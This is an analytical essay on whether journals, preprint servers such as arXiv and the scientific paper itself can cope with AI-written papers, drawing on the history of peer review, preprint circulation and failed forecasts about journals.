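# Can the Scientific Paper Survive Mass AI Writing? Journals, Preprints and Their Possible Replacements

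## What journals, preprints and papers do for science

A scientific paper describes the question, method and result of a piece of research and what the authors make of the result, with references to earlier work. Most papers appear in journals, which are periodicals with specialist editors. The oldest journals date from 1665. In many fields authors also post preprints, which are versions put online before, or without, refereeing by a journal. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists mostly use arXiv, a free preprint server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and that now holds more than three million papers.

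AI systems can now write competent papers faster than people can referee or read them. Journals and preprint servers do several separate jobs for science, and whether they can cope depends on what those jobs are.

### From manuscript to journal

Universities and grant agencies pay for the writing, through researchers' salaries. Journals generally pay nothing for the text.

To post a preprint, an author uploads the manuscript to a server, where moderators briefly check that it belongs there but don't judge whether it is correct. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described arXiv's routine in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). A volunteer moderator usually glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. Established authors' papers normally pass, and new authors get a closer look. A small share of submissions goes on hold because they are in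 the wrong category, fall outside arXiv's scope or are, in Sigurðsson's words, "completely deranged rubbish".

Neither authors nor readers pay arXiv. Physics Today (2026) put arXiv's expenses for fiscal 2025 at about $6.7 million, with a deficit of $297,000 that Cornell University, its host until this year, covered. More than 270 organisations pay membership fees of up to $10,000 a year, according to Science, and three philanthropic funders have promised $17.2 million over three to five years, as Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's blog. arXiv is cheap to run for the service it provides. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), another post on the blog, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024. At that monthly rate, arXiv spends less than $30 a paper, with moderators working unpaid.

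The journal route is slower. An editor, often an academic, reads the submission and either rejects it at once or sends it to referees, typically two or three other specialists who write reports assessing it. This is called refereeing, or peer review. The authors then revise the paper, and the editor uses the reports to decide whether to accept it. In mathematics this can take more than a year. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, quotes median waits from submission to acceptance of 12.2 to 17 months at four journals. After a rejection the authors try another journal, where new referees repeat the work because the earlier reports are often lost.

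Referees mostly work unpaid. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that they spent over 100 million hours on reports in 2020, and values US referees' time alone at more than $1.5 billion. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) cites a study of biomedicine in which 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the refereeing. Moreno, who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, concludes that science has enough qualified people but too few who agree to review. Extra submissions therefore go to the same small group.

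Publishing also costs money. Either libraries pay for subscriptions, or authors (in practice their funders and universities) pay a fee, called the article processing charge, to make an article free to read. Some journals charge this fee for every article, which is called gold open access. Hybrid journals still sell subscriptions but let authors pay to make individual articles free. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at $15.08 billion for 2019 to 2025, including about $3.7 billion in 2025. The seven-year total works out to roughly $2,700 for each of the 5.6 million articles in the data. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the estimate uses list prices and doesn't account for discounts or waivers.

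A journal article costs about a hundred times as much as a preprint, not counting the referees' time. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) makes the usual complaint that universities pay salaries to produce the work and then pay again to read it, while the large commercial publishers keep margins above thirty percent. The complaint is fair as far as price goes, but it does not explain why universities keep paying.

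### Clarke's five functions

In 2010, the publishing consultant Michael Clarke asked why the web had not disrupted journals, even though Tim Berners-Lee had built it to help scientists share research. His essay *Why Hasn't Scientific Publishing Been Disrupted Already?*, published on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, divides what journals do into five functions.

Journals began with the jobs of getting findings to other researchers (dissemination) and establishing who found a result and when (registration). Clarke thought neither job still required a journal, since anyone can post a paper online and a preprint server records the date.

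Validation is checking that a result is sound, which journals do through refereeing. Filtration is helping readers decide what deserves their attention. Journals filter by subject, because most serve one specialty, and by rank, because each field has a rough order of prestige and busy readers can start with the top journals. Designation means that publication in a journal serves as a mark of quality in hiring, promotion and funding. Clarke thought designation was the hardest function to replace. A university that relies on publication records needs a working alternative before it can drop them, and in 2010 Clarke saw no alternatives "or even credible experiments".

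Clarke therefore forecast that journals would not be disrupted in the foreseeable future. He argued that validation, filtration and designation were matters of culture, and that new technology would only add to what journals already did. The forecast has held up well. When the blog reprinted the essay as *Revisiting Why Hasn't Scientific Publishing Been Disrupted Already* (2016), the editor remarked that two online networks it mentions, UniPHY and Nature Network, had since disappeared while journals continued.

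The reasoning is now weaker than the forecast. In 2010 no software could read a paper and write a plausible report on it. Language models can, so technology now affects validation and filtration in a way Clarke had no reason to expect. Designation is different because it depends on what committees choose to count.

Goldman, a mathematician at the French research organisation CNRS, considers the same five functions and concludes that journals still serve only one, designation. arXiv handles dissemination and registration. Goldman writes that many referees skim the introduction and send a hasty report, and that a language model's audit now deserves more trust than a human's, including Goldman's own. As for filtration, specialists usually know what a paper is worth long before a journal publishes it.

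Moreno agrees that refereeing never guaranteed correctness but still thinks it indispensable, because it exposes claims and methods to informed criticism before they enter the certified literature. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between fields. A reader can in principle check a proof from the text alone, but an empirical study rests on data and choices that the text only partly reveals, so a critic who knows how such studies go wrong matters more there. It is also unclear from the figures how much refereeing achieves. Sigurðsson cites repeated findings that most papers change little between preprint and journal, but adds that a change as small as inserting the word "no" can reverse a claim.

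Moreno's list of journal functions includes archiving, or keeping papers findable for decades, which Clarke's list leaves out. Journals share that job with servers and university libraries, and people rarely discuss it until someone proposes closing one of them.

### One paper and the bodies around it

*New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* (2026), by Larry Guth of MIT and James Maynard of Oxford, is an example of how the functions of scientific publishing have spread out. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. They proved a tighter limit on how many exceptions of a certain kind the hypothesis could have, the first improvement on a bound from 1940.

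They posted it on arXiv in May 2024, which disseminated and registered the result within a day. Filtration followed quickly, without a journal. Henryk Iwaniec of Rutgers University called the result sensational in Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers*. Scientific American's *The Biggest Problem in Mathematics Is Finally a Step Closer* reported that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had called it "a remarkable breakthrough" on Mastodon. The *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most prestigious journals in the field, accepted the paper on 11 April 2025 and published it in March 2026, nearly two years after the preprint.

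The *Annals* referees formally validated the result, although leading specialists were already treating it as real by then. The referees' work was not redundant, because public praise is not a line-by-line check. But the journal's main contribution was designation. A hiring committee with no number theorist on it can recognize the standing of an *Annals* paper even if it can't understand Dirichlet polynomials.

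Few papers get magazine coverage or a post from Tao. For an ordinary preprint by unknown authors, the journal's name may be the only filter, and the referees may be the only people who ever read it closely. Any argument that journals have lost their purpose is therefore weaker for most papers than for famous results.

The example also shows the difference between a paper and the institutions that handle it. A paper is a text in connected prose, with formulas, meant for a person to read from question to conclusion. arXiv is an institution with servers, staff and moderators, and the *Annals* is another, with editors, referees and a reputation. The text went through both, and the University of Oxford's repository also holds a free copy of the accepted version.

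### Three senses of "survive"

The question of whether the scientific paper can survive therefore has three possible meanings.

The paper survives as a form of writing if researchers keep producing and reading connected accounts of their work, whoever or whatever drafts them and wherever they appear. It survives as an institution if journals still organise refereeing and preprint servers still take in and moderate papers, with enough money and labour to do so properly. It survives only as a mark of quality if committees still give weight to a journal's name but researchers no longer rely on the journal to check results or to help them choose what to read.

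Any of these outcomes could happen without the others. A journal could drop prose papers and publish structured records instead, which store results as linked claims, data, code and logs that software can read. Papers like Guth and Maynard's could keep circulating on servers after the last journal had closed. Goldman describes mathematics as already close to the case where only the mark of quality survives, and sees that as a reason to get rid of journals. Clarke's analysis suggests that the mark of quality might equally be what keeps journals in business.

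### Language models, agents and Lean

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write prose, computer code and mathematics on request. An agent is a language model that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search. Given a research question, an agent might look up earlier work, run an analysis, fix the code when it fails and then draft the paper. An AI referee is a language model that writes an assessment of a paper, either on its own or for a human referee.

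An AI-written paper is one whose text a language model mostly produced, whoever or whatever did the research. An AI-assisted paper is one by people who used a language model for part of the research or the writing. Neither label measures how much of the thinking a machine did. In February 2026 a group of physicists posted a preprint on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, showing that an interaction many had assumed impossible can occur. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the company's model proposed the central formula and a second, internal model proved it. Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that the proof took the model 12 hours, and that the group then needed a week to break down the solution, check it by hand and turn it into a paper. The paper therefore counts as AI-assisted, although models supplied both the formula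 and the proof.

Mathematicians can shorten the checking by writing formal proofs, which are proofs in a programming language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to referee the logic. Lean cannot verify a laboratory experiment in this way, or determine whether a theorem deserves attention. Sigurðsson expects AI to bring "a lot of papers that are correct but that nobody cares about". If that is right, filtration will be the harder problem once validation is easy.

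### What the evidence can show

All evidence about the future of the scientific paper is indirect, and submission counts are the clearest example. According to Boboris's figures, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. That count measures the load on moderators, but not how many of the papers a language model wrote, how many are any good, or whether anyone reads them.

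Much of the other evidence concerns validation and filtration, which researchers can test with a set of papers and a model. Designation is harder to study because it happens inside hiring and funding committees, and the most direct evidence comes from interviews and surveys.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | How earlier media changed, and how slowly | Whether AI resembles print or the web in the ways that matter |
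| Counts of submissions | The load on servers, editors and referees | The quality of the papers, or who reads them |
| Experiments with AI referees | How often models catch errors or agree with human referees | Whether authors, editors and committees will accept a model's verdict |
| Cost arguments | Which steps become cheap and which stay scarce | What institutions will do about it |
| Agent-run venues | That software can run the whole process | That anyone will treat the output as a credential |
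| Cases from mathematics and physics | In detail, what happens when AI results arrive in bulk | What will happen in fields built on experiments or patients |
| Tests of new formats | Whether people or software use a result more easily in another form | Whether researchers will switch without a career reason to |
| Interviews and surveys | What researchers value, fear and say they reward | What they will do when a job or a grant depends on it |

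## The historical record: printing, journals and refereeing

Journals took on Clarke's five functions at different times, over about three centuries. They began by spreading news. Researchers came to depend on them for credit during the nineteenth century, and refereeing became a general norm only in the late twentieth. Over the same period, printing became far cheaper and the number of papers grew enormously, so scientists have already had to cope with more text than they could read.

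### Letters, books and the *Philosophical Transactions*

Before 1665, someone with a finding to announce wrote letters or published a book. A letter was quick but reached few people, and each extra copy had to be written by hand. A book reached more people but took much longer to produce.

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, and the journal is still running. *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) draws on the Society's archive to show that Oldenburg did not invent peer review, although many accounts credit him with it. He ran the journal as a private venture and seldom relied on anyone else's judgement. He had no pile of submissions to choose from, so he had to find material himself, mostly through his letters to scholars across Europe.

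Printed periodicals made it cheaper to reach many readers, since one printing replaced many handwritten copies. Dissemination was therefore the first function to move to journals, and dated issues also helped to establish who had found something first. The move was very slow. According to Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, a researcher around 1800 could still claim a discovery in a lecture, pamphlet, newspaper or book, but by 1900 the claim had to appear in a reputable journal.

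Journals took on the job of distributing research without also taking on the job of validating it. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor whom the Royal Society had turned down as a member, published a mocking review of the weakest papers in the *Philosophical Transactions*. One described a way of catching waterfowl in Ceylon, in which the hunter waded in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head and pulled the birds under by their feet. Hill held the Society responsible for these papers, although it had never officially owned the journal.

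The Society responded in 1752 by taking over the journal and giving the decisions to a committee. Its members read abstracts of the papers and voted by secret ballot, without discussion. They mostly just rejected unsuitable papers, and in the decades around 1800 about 65% of the papers read at meetings appeared in the *Transactions*. Until 1957, each part of the journal carried a notice that the Society's rule was "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject", so the facts and the reasoning remained the author's responsibility.

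### Cheap printing and the weekly journals

Steam presses and machine-made paper made printing much cheaper in the nineteenth century and allowed periodicals to appear more often. The French Académie des Sciences founded a weekly, the *Comptes rendus*, in 1835. Baldwin, drawing on the historian Alex Csiszar, writes that the Académie chose not to ask for reports on papers before printing them because reports would slow publication. *Nature*, a commercial weekly, followed in 1869.

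Commercial editors had regular issues to fill, so they were usually trying to attract papers and saw little point in waiting for referees. They decided for themselves what to print. This did not harm their journals' reputations, and *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* published much important work this way. Authors in fast-moving fields such as physics liked the speed.

The Royal Society also began to publish faster. In 1831 it started the *Proceedings*, which came out monthly during the Society's session and summarised the papers read at meetings, while the *Transactions* appeared twice a year. The Society first printed 750 copies, about a hundred more than it had fellows, and had doubled the print run by 1833.

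Over most of the nineteenth century, cheaper and faster printing helped journals take over dissemination and registration from books, pamphlets and lectures. Publishing still strained the Royal Society's budget. In 1894 the treasurer, John Evans, warned the Council that the cost of its publications was soaring, and a government grant the following year did not solve the problem. The Council limited pages and illustrations, but authors regularly found ways around the limits, and some *Transactions* papers later ran to more than a hundred pages.

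### Why the Royal Society began to referee

In 1830 two fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Bozzi Granville, attacked the way the Society chose papers. Babbage published a reform committee's report, which asked for time to examine papers carefully. Granville argued that research had become too specialised for a committee of twenty-one to judge all of it.

In 1831 the Cambridge scholar William Whewell proposed that two fellows of the Royal Society write a joint report on each paper, and that the Society publish the report. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock tried this first, but they disagreed so strongly about the paper that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon gave up joint reports and stopped publishing reports. It continued to use written reports, but kept them confidential to the Society.

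Referees made the *Transactions* more selective. By the 1850s the Society sent only about half of the papers it received to referees and published only about 30% in the *Transactions*. Short papers cost little to print, so the Society published them in the *Proceedings* without refereeing. Long, illustrated papers were expensive, and referees helped decide which were worth the money. In an 1894 letter of guidance, the Society asked referees whether the author could shorten the text or use fewer illustrations, and from 1907 it also gave them an estimate of the printing cost.

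In effect, the Society used its fellows' unpaid time to save money on printing. That made sense when pages were expensive and specialists were few enough to know one another. Now another page online costs almost nothing, and referees' time is scarce.

Journals took on the function of designation, or conferring prestige, well before scientists expected them to guarantee that a result was sound. From 1840, a fellow of the Royal Society could get a discount on life membership by publishing a paper in its *Transactions*, which was accepted as evidence of scientific merit, but not by publishing one in its *Proceedings*. The Society still denied that it vouched for anything it printed. Authors valued its approval anyway, according to the University of St Andrews' *What was the function of early peer review?* (2018), and by the early twentieth century publication in a learned society's journal carried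 real weight in British academic careers.

The Society also had an older filter, which required a fellow to present, or "communicate", every paper and so vouch for it. This worked while most authors were fellows. Non-fellows wrote barely 40% of submissions in the 1860s but over 60% by the early twentieth century, and Evans doubted that the fellows who presented these papers were checking them properly. In 1936 another fellow blamed the growing bulk of routine papers on supervisors too keen to push their students forward.

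Refereeing also had critics. In 1845 the Society's referees rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the theory of gases. Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, found the paper in the archive and published it in 1892. He remarked that learned societies were a poor outlet for speculative work by unknown authors. The chemist Henry Armstrong, who sat on the Council, called refereeing "an anachronism" in 1902.

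Other scientists wanted more refereeing. The physiologist Michael Foster called the worst papers of the time "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". As complaints like this spread, scientists began to see referees as protecting the whole scientific literature, rather than mainly protecting one learned society from embarrassment.

### Abstracting journals

Abstracting journals were another response to the growing number of papers. They print short summaries of papers published elsewhere, so readers can follow a field without opening every journal in it. Physics had one by 1900, and mathematics had two by the 1940s. Meteorology got its own in January 1950, when nearly every other science already had one.

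Over about half a century, abstracts made papers quicker to find, and part of the filtering moved from journals to abstracting services. It is hard to say how much this helped, because hardly anyone had studied how scientists used abstracts by 1948, when the Royal Society held a conference on scientific information. Fleming (1950), in *Scientific Information*, a review of the proceedings, reports small-scale evidence that abstracts prompted about a third of requests for original papers.

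A survey for the same conference shows why readers needed the help. A group of scientists listed 1,821 papers they had read carefully, from 427 journals. Six journals supplied a quarter of the papers and thirty supplied half. A scientist who followed only the leading journals would have missed a large part of what colleagues found worth reading.

Ten years later the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who had organised the survey, wrote in *The Transmission of Scientific Information* that even conscientious readers could no longer keep up with the abstracts. Abstracting had helped for a while, but the literature had kept growing. Bernal also cited a count at the Science Library in London, where readers had not consulted 4,300 of its 9,100 periodicals in one year.

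### Price's growth curve

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, was one of the first to measure that growth. In Price (1951), *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, he counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts* and found that the total grew exponentially between the wars, doubling every ten or eleven years. He also counted papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Starting from one paper in 1760, the total doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number a year. Price suspected that the research front had moved on and the field had stopped attracting new people.

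In a 1961 book, Price estimated that the number of journals had doubled every fifteen years, as Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) recounts. A century contains 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, such doublings, and 2 multiplied by itself 6.7 times is roughly 100. A field with 50 journals would have about 5,000 a century later. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 100 years |
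|---|---|---|
| Price, physics papers between the wars | 10 to 11 years | 550 to 1,000 times |
| Price, number of journals | 15 years | about 100 times |
| Bornmann and colleagues, publications in four databases | 17.3 years | about 55 times |

The last row comes from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which used much larger databases than Price had and estimated growth of 4.10% a year since the beginnings of modern science. It also found that five periods with different rates fit the data better than a single rate, and it links these periods to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Price's "law" is therefore better read as a long-run average. Another weakness, which Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out, is that his journal curve counts every journal ever founded, including those that had closed.

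Estimates for the twentieth century alone are closer to Price's. *Confined to grow?* (Daruka, 2014) reports that the number of published items rose 300-fold after 1900, which works out to a doubling about every fourteen years. *A Century of Science* (2017) puts the doubling time at twelve years, with interruptions during both world wars. Some of the difference may come from databases covering recent work better than old work.

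Price did not expect such growth to last. In 1963 he predicted that science would run short of money and talented people, and many scholars accepted this, according to *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024). Baker and Powell describe an extraordinary expansion instead. Price's failed forecast is a reason not to assume that a surge in papers must soon reach a natural limit.

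### Bernal's plan to replace journals

Bernal's 1939 book *The Social Function of Science* proposed, according to a contemporary review, replacing bulky journals with microfilm and a sorting system that would send papers to the people who needed them. For the 1948 conference he wrote a "Provisional Scheme for Central Distribution of Scientific Publications", under which scientists would name their fields and automatically receive single papers in them, instead of bound issues full of papers on other subjects.

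If it had worked, the scheme would have cut the time readers spent searching and moved the distribution of papers, and much of their filtering, from journals to a central service. The learned societies were horrified. The Royal Anthropological Institute joined the campaign against it, and its catalogue *Scientific Information Conference, 1948, and Related Documents* lists the letters. The Institute particularly objected that a "National Distributing Authority" might decide which publication a paper should go to. The chemist Michael Polanyi called the proposals "absurd and dangerous". Bernal was prominent on the political left, and his opponents included the Society for Freedom in Science, which fought outside control of research. *The Times* condemned the plan in an editorial.

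Bernal withdrew the plan. East (1998), in *Professor Bernal's 'insidious and cavalier proposals'*, says he did so before the conference, because of hostility from the societies and the press. Bernal remembered withdrawing it at the conference, because the reading survey had shown that most scientists used libraries rather than relying on reprints as he did. The drawbacks of bound journals mostly disappeared in libraries. The two explanations are compatible, although Bernal had an obvious reason to prefer the one based on the survey.

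Later trials suggest that the plan would have struggled even without the campaign. Britain's Physical and Chemical Societies each tried a more limited version, in which members marked a form to order the papers they wanted. Both failed, according to Bernal, because scientists "cannot be bothered even to make a mark on a form". His own plan would have sent papers without a form, but he doubted that this would have worked either. Today arXiv distributes single papers by subject, much as Bernal wanted, but no authority decides where an author must publish.

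### Refereeing becomes the norm

In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein a critical referee's report on his paper about gravitational waves. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show it to specialists before publication, and withdrew the paper. His reaction was less arrogant than it now sounds, because refereeing was not yet routine at the journal. As Baldwin (2017) explains in *In referees we trust?*, it had printed Einstein's previous paper, a famous attack on quantum theory, without sending it to a referee, and it began refereeing all papers only in the 1960s.

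Journals turned to outside referees partly because editors had too much work. The editorial board of *Science* did all the journal's refereeing until the 1950s, when members complained about the hundreds of technical papers and began sending them out. The founding editor of the *American Journal of Medicine* had wanted to decide quickly and almost alone, but by the 1960s he too needed outside referees. Sending papers out shifted the work to other scientists without reducing it. One Royal Society referee wrote in 1950 that with much more heavy refereeing "it is goodbye to any chance of doing real scientific work myself".

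Editors wanted help because of their workload, but Baldwin gives a political explanation for why scientists came to see refereeing as the mark of real science. US government spending on science grew about 25-fold by 1953 (Baldwin's two accounts differ on whether to count from before the war or from 1948), and by the 1970s members of Congress were asking what the public had got for its money. In 1975 Representative John Conlan demanded the names and full reports of the referees who advised the National Science Foundation, a government funding agency. At the hearings that followed, scientists and officials defended expert review as essential to science. Expert review let scientists show that someone was checking how they spent public money, while they kept control of the decisions. The term "peer review" spread to journals in the same decade.

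Journals elsewhere followed later. *Nature* made refereeing standard in 1973, when a new editor wanted to end accusations of cronyism. The editors of *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, were still complaining in 1989 that Americans expected too much of peer review, but they used more and more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers. By the 1990s few journals still resisted refereeing. *The Lancet*'s response to American expectations supports Baldwin's account, although it is hard to separate the effect of politics from that of the growth in papers.

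This change took about 160 years from Whewell's proposal, and no fall in the cost of publishing explains it. The change gave journals the role of validating research, which many people now think journals always had. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2011 that peer review was crucial to the reputation of research, but noted that there was "little solid evidence on its efficacy".

### How far the past is a guide

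Science can do without universal refereeing. It did so until well into the twentieth century, and physicists developed relativity and quantum theory during that time. But researchers in 1900 had fewer papers to read and could often judge an author by reputation. A reader facing thousands of competent papers by strangers has much less information for judging them.

The earlier changes also suggest that habits of awarding credit change slowly. Cheap printing could spread a result within a week in the 1830s, but journals did not become the only respectable place to claim one until about 1900. If AI has a similar effect, journals may keep their prestige long after researchers stop relying on them for anything else. This is only a reasonable guess from a handful of cases, and much of the detailed evidence comes from the Royal Society, which kept unusually good records but was in many ways an unusual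 publisher.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the supply of readers. Price thought it reasonable to assume that the number of papers published each year was proportional to the number of researchers, and his rough calculations supported this for the years before 1951. More papers therefore came with more people who could read and referee them, whereas AI can add papers without adding readers. Growth is also faster now. Submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in the two years to September 2026, and at that pace they would grow a hundredfold in about thirteen years, an increase that took journals a century on Price's estimate. The pace may not last, but on the estimates above, past editors and referees had roughly ten to seventeen years to adjust to each doubling.

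## The historical record: circulated preprints, arXiv and online journals

Since the 1960s, photocopying, email and the web have cut the cost of sending a paper to one more reader to almost nothing, so researchers can share papers without a journal. Biologists organised this on a large scale in the 1960s, but journals ended it within six years. Physicists began doing something similar in 1991 with arXiv, which now runs alongside the journals.

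### The Information Exchange Groups

In 1961 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began copying unpublished papers and mailing them to biologists. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes this largely forgotten scheme, the Information Exchange Groups, which was run by Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old NIH administrator. Each group covered one narrow topic. Members sent in papers, comments or anything else they liked, and the NIH paid to copy and mail these memos to everyone in the group. The memos also counted as evidence of who had found something first.

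The first group, on how cells produce energy, grew from 32 members to 386 in four years. By the end of 1965 the scheme had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 memos. About 80% of the memos were articles, and journals had already accepted roughly a third of those. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, refused to join at first because he thought biologists already communicated too carelessly and too fast. He later used a group to circulate his "wobble hypothesis" about how cells read the genetic code.

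Copying was still expensive. Each copy of a memo cost 10 to 50 cents, so sending one to the 1,100 people who signed up for the group on nucleic acids cost between $110 and $550. The NIH expected to spend $400,000 in 1967, and the bill rose with the number of memos and the number of members.

Journals forced the scheme to close before it became too expensive to run. In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists, which published *The Journal of Immunology*, voted 56 to 39 against publishing articles that the immunology group had circulated. That September, editors from 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any article that had gone out as a memo. In November the NIH announced that it would close the groups the following March.

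The editors objected to duplicate publication, breaches of copyright and the lack of refereeing. David Green, the biochemist who chaired the first group, thought they were really afraid that journals would lose prestige if the NIH delivered the same papers six months to a year earlier. Both explanations could be true. Members valued the service, and 94% of those who answered a survey said a memo had influenced a research decision for the better. But their careers depended on journals, even though the NIH spread results faster. Few could risk having journals refuse their papers, and only one group, on interferon, carried on.

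### The Ingelfinger rule

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere. Samuel Goudsmit, editor of *Physical Review Letters*, had stated a similar policy in 1960, but it became known as the Ingelfinger rule. Several other journals adopted the rule, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* later extended it to material on websites.

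Editors defended the rule as a way to prevent duplicate publication and to discourage scientists from talking to the press before their work had been refereed. Critics said it protected the journals' income. The rule made authors choose between circulating a result early and getting credit for it in a journal. Biologists recognised only journal publication as a claim to a discovery, so they had a strong reason to choose the journal.

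Journals defeated another plan in 1999. Harold Varmus, then head of the NIH, proposed e-Biomed, an online archive of biomedical papers that would include preprints. Individual scientists mostly supported it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* raised the serious objection that faulty clinical papers could harm patients, but it also warned that the plan would have "probably disastrous effects" on journals' paid circulation. Varmus dropped the preprints within four months, and the project became PubMed Central, an archive of articles that journals had already accepted.

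### Mailed preprints in high-energy physics

Physicists also planned a preprint exchange in the 1960s. To save money, it would send only one copy of each preprint to each participating library. Goudsmit objected that a central register would give an unrefereed preprint "virtually the same status as a formal publication". The plan shrank to a one-year trial of a service that announced new preprints and left readers to request copies from the authors.

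In January 1969 the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a particle physics laboratory, launched a catalogue called Preprints in Particles and Fields, which had about 1,600 subscribers within a year. A survey cited in *Automating the Horae* (2016) found that high-energy physicists were then circulating roughly 3,000 new preprints a year, with little common policy on who should receive them. *The slow evolution of electronic publishing* (Odlyzko, 1997) recounts that by the 1980s each department was mailing its preprints to several hundred other institutions and spending tens of thousands of dollars a year to do so.

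This system probably lasted because no single organization ran it. Editors could pressure one agency with one budget, but not easily hundreds of departments that each paid their own postage. The catalogue was also cheap to produce, since it listed papers without copying them.

However, authors mailed their newest work to a small number of people first, and researchers at less prestigious institutions often saw it late or never.

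### How arXiv began

Paul Ginsparg wanted to fix that inequality. In June 1991, at a physics centre in Aspen, Colorado, he heard a colleague worry that emailed papers would fill up his disk allocation while he was travelling. In *It was twenty years ago today*, Ginsparg (2011) says the remark gave him the idea for a central computer that would store each paper once, alert subscribers to it and send the full text only to people who asked. Joanne Cohn, a young physicist in Princeton, had already been collecting papers by hand and emailing them to more than a hundred people. Ginsparg automated the process with simple software he wrote in a couple of afternoons.

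The server received its first paper on 14 August 1991. Ginsparg expected about 100 papers a year from one small subfield and received 400 in the first six months. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, by which time printed copies would have arrived in the post. Another physicist pointed out that searching the server was easier than finding a photocopy in one's office, so Ginsparg never deleted anything. Within 12 to 18 months, the server was the main way theorists in high-energy physics communicated.

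arXiv spread from one specialty to the next and passed half a million papers in 2008 and a million in 2014, according to *On how the Cyberspace arose to fulfill theoretical physicists' needs* (2017). Submissions rose from around 20,000 a year in 1997 to an expected 120,000 in 2017, which works out to a doubling about every eight years.

arXiv also took over registration. It dates every version of a paper and keeps the old ones, so an author can't quietly backdate a claim. Stanford's catalogue began listing arXiv numbers, which made the papers easy to cite. In *Preprint Déjà Vu*, Ginsparg (2017) describes how experimental physicists, who were slower to join than theorists, started using arXiv when a field suddenly became competitive. When researchers found new families of superconductors in 2001 and 2008, laboratories rushed to post their results on arXiv to claim priority, and they kept using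 it afterwards.

Journals made little attempt to stop this. Physics journals were not yet online in 1991, and by the time they were, their authors relied on arXiv. The American Physical Society, which publishes *Physical Review*, endorsed arXiv in the late 1990s. Journals accepted it partly because it had grown gradually and they had evidently lost neither money nor prestige.

### Forecasts that journals would end

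Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, predicted in *Tragic loss or good riddance?* (1995) that traditional scholarly journals "will likely disappear within 10 to 20 years". He argued mainly from cost. Mathematicians published about 50,000 papers a year, which would easily fit on a $3,000 disk, while a good mathematics library spent over $100,000 a year on subscriptions. He expected that a dean would eventually ask a department to give up either its journals or a job, and that the department would give up the journals if preprints were free by then.

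He expected refereeing to continue. Readers would attach comments to papers, editors would still appoint referees, and some of the new electronic publications might keep the old journal titles.

In *Subversive Proposal* (1994), Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, urged all researchers to put their papers on public servers immediately. He predicted that publishers would then have to collect their costs in advance from authors, universities or governments, or be replaced by new electronic publishers. He expected print and subscriptions to disappear but wanted refereeing to continue.

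Both were right that journals would move online, and this happened faster than some publishers expected. In 1991 an American Physical Society task force forecast that electronic journals would not be widely available until about 2020, but the society was on course to have all its journals online by 1998. Harnad was also partly right about payment, since many journals now charge authors instead of readers.

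The forecasts were wrong about the end of subscription journals and the price of online ones. Odlyzko estimated that $300 to $1,000 a paper would pay for a very good online journal, but the average open-access fee is roughly $2,700. Subscription journals are still in business more than thirty years after his forecast.

Both men later judged their own predictions fairly harshly. Odlyzko (2013), in *Open Access, library and publisher competition, and the evolution of general commerce*, admits he underestimated academic inertia. He had originally predicted that the expensive journals would change little for about a decade and probably collapse after two, and said he would now double both figures. On that schedule the collapse would come by the mid-2030s, so the revised forecast could still come true.

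Odlyzko also found that publishers had used the web to defend themselves. Sending an electronic journal to another library costs almost nothing, so large publishers sold libraries bundles of titles, known as "Big Deals". The median large research library in the US and Canada received 21,187 periodicals in 1989–90 and 80,292 in 2009–10, with nearly all of the increase in the last few years of that period. Researchers who could read almost everything through their library had less reason to demand free alternatives.

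Harnad's plan failed at an earlier step, because most authors did not post their papers. In *The 1994 Subversive Proposal at 15* (Harnad, 2009), he conceded that researchers in most fields did not want to make unrefereed drafts public. Some feared embarrassment, some thought the practice unscholarly, and others worried that an unchecked result could endanger public health. He concluded that universities and funders would have to require authors to post the refereed versions.

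Odlyzko's second forecast was the best of the period. In 1997 he expected journals to go online within a few years but to keep much the same form, with deeper changes taking decades. He had noticed that the physicists who relied on Ginsparg's server were still publishing most of their papers in journals, "primarily" for certification of quality.

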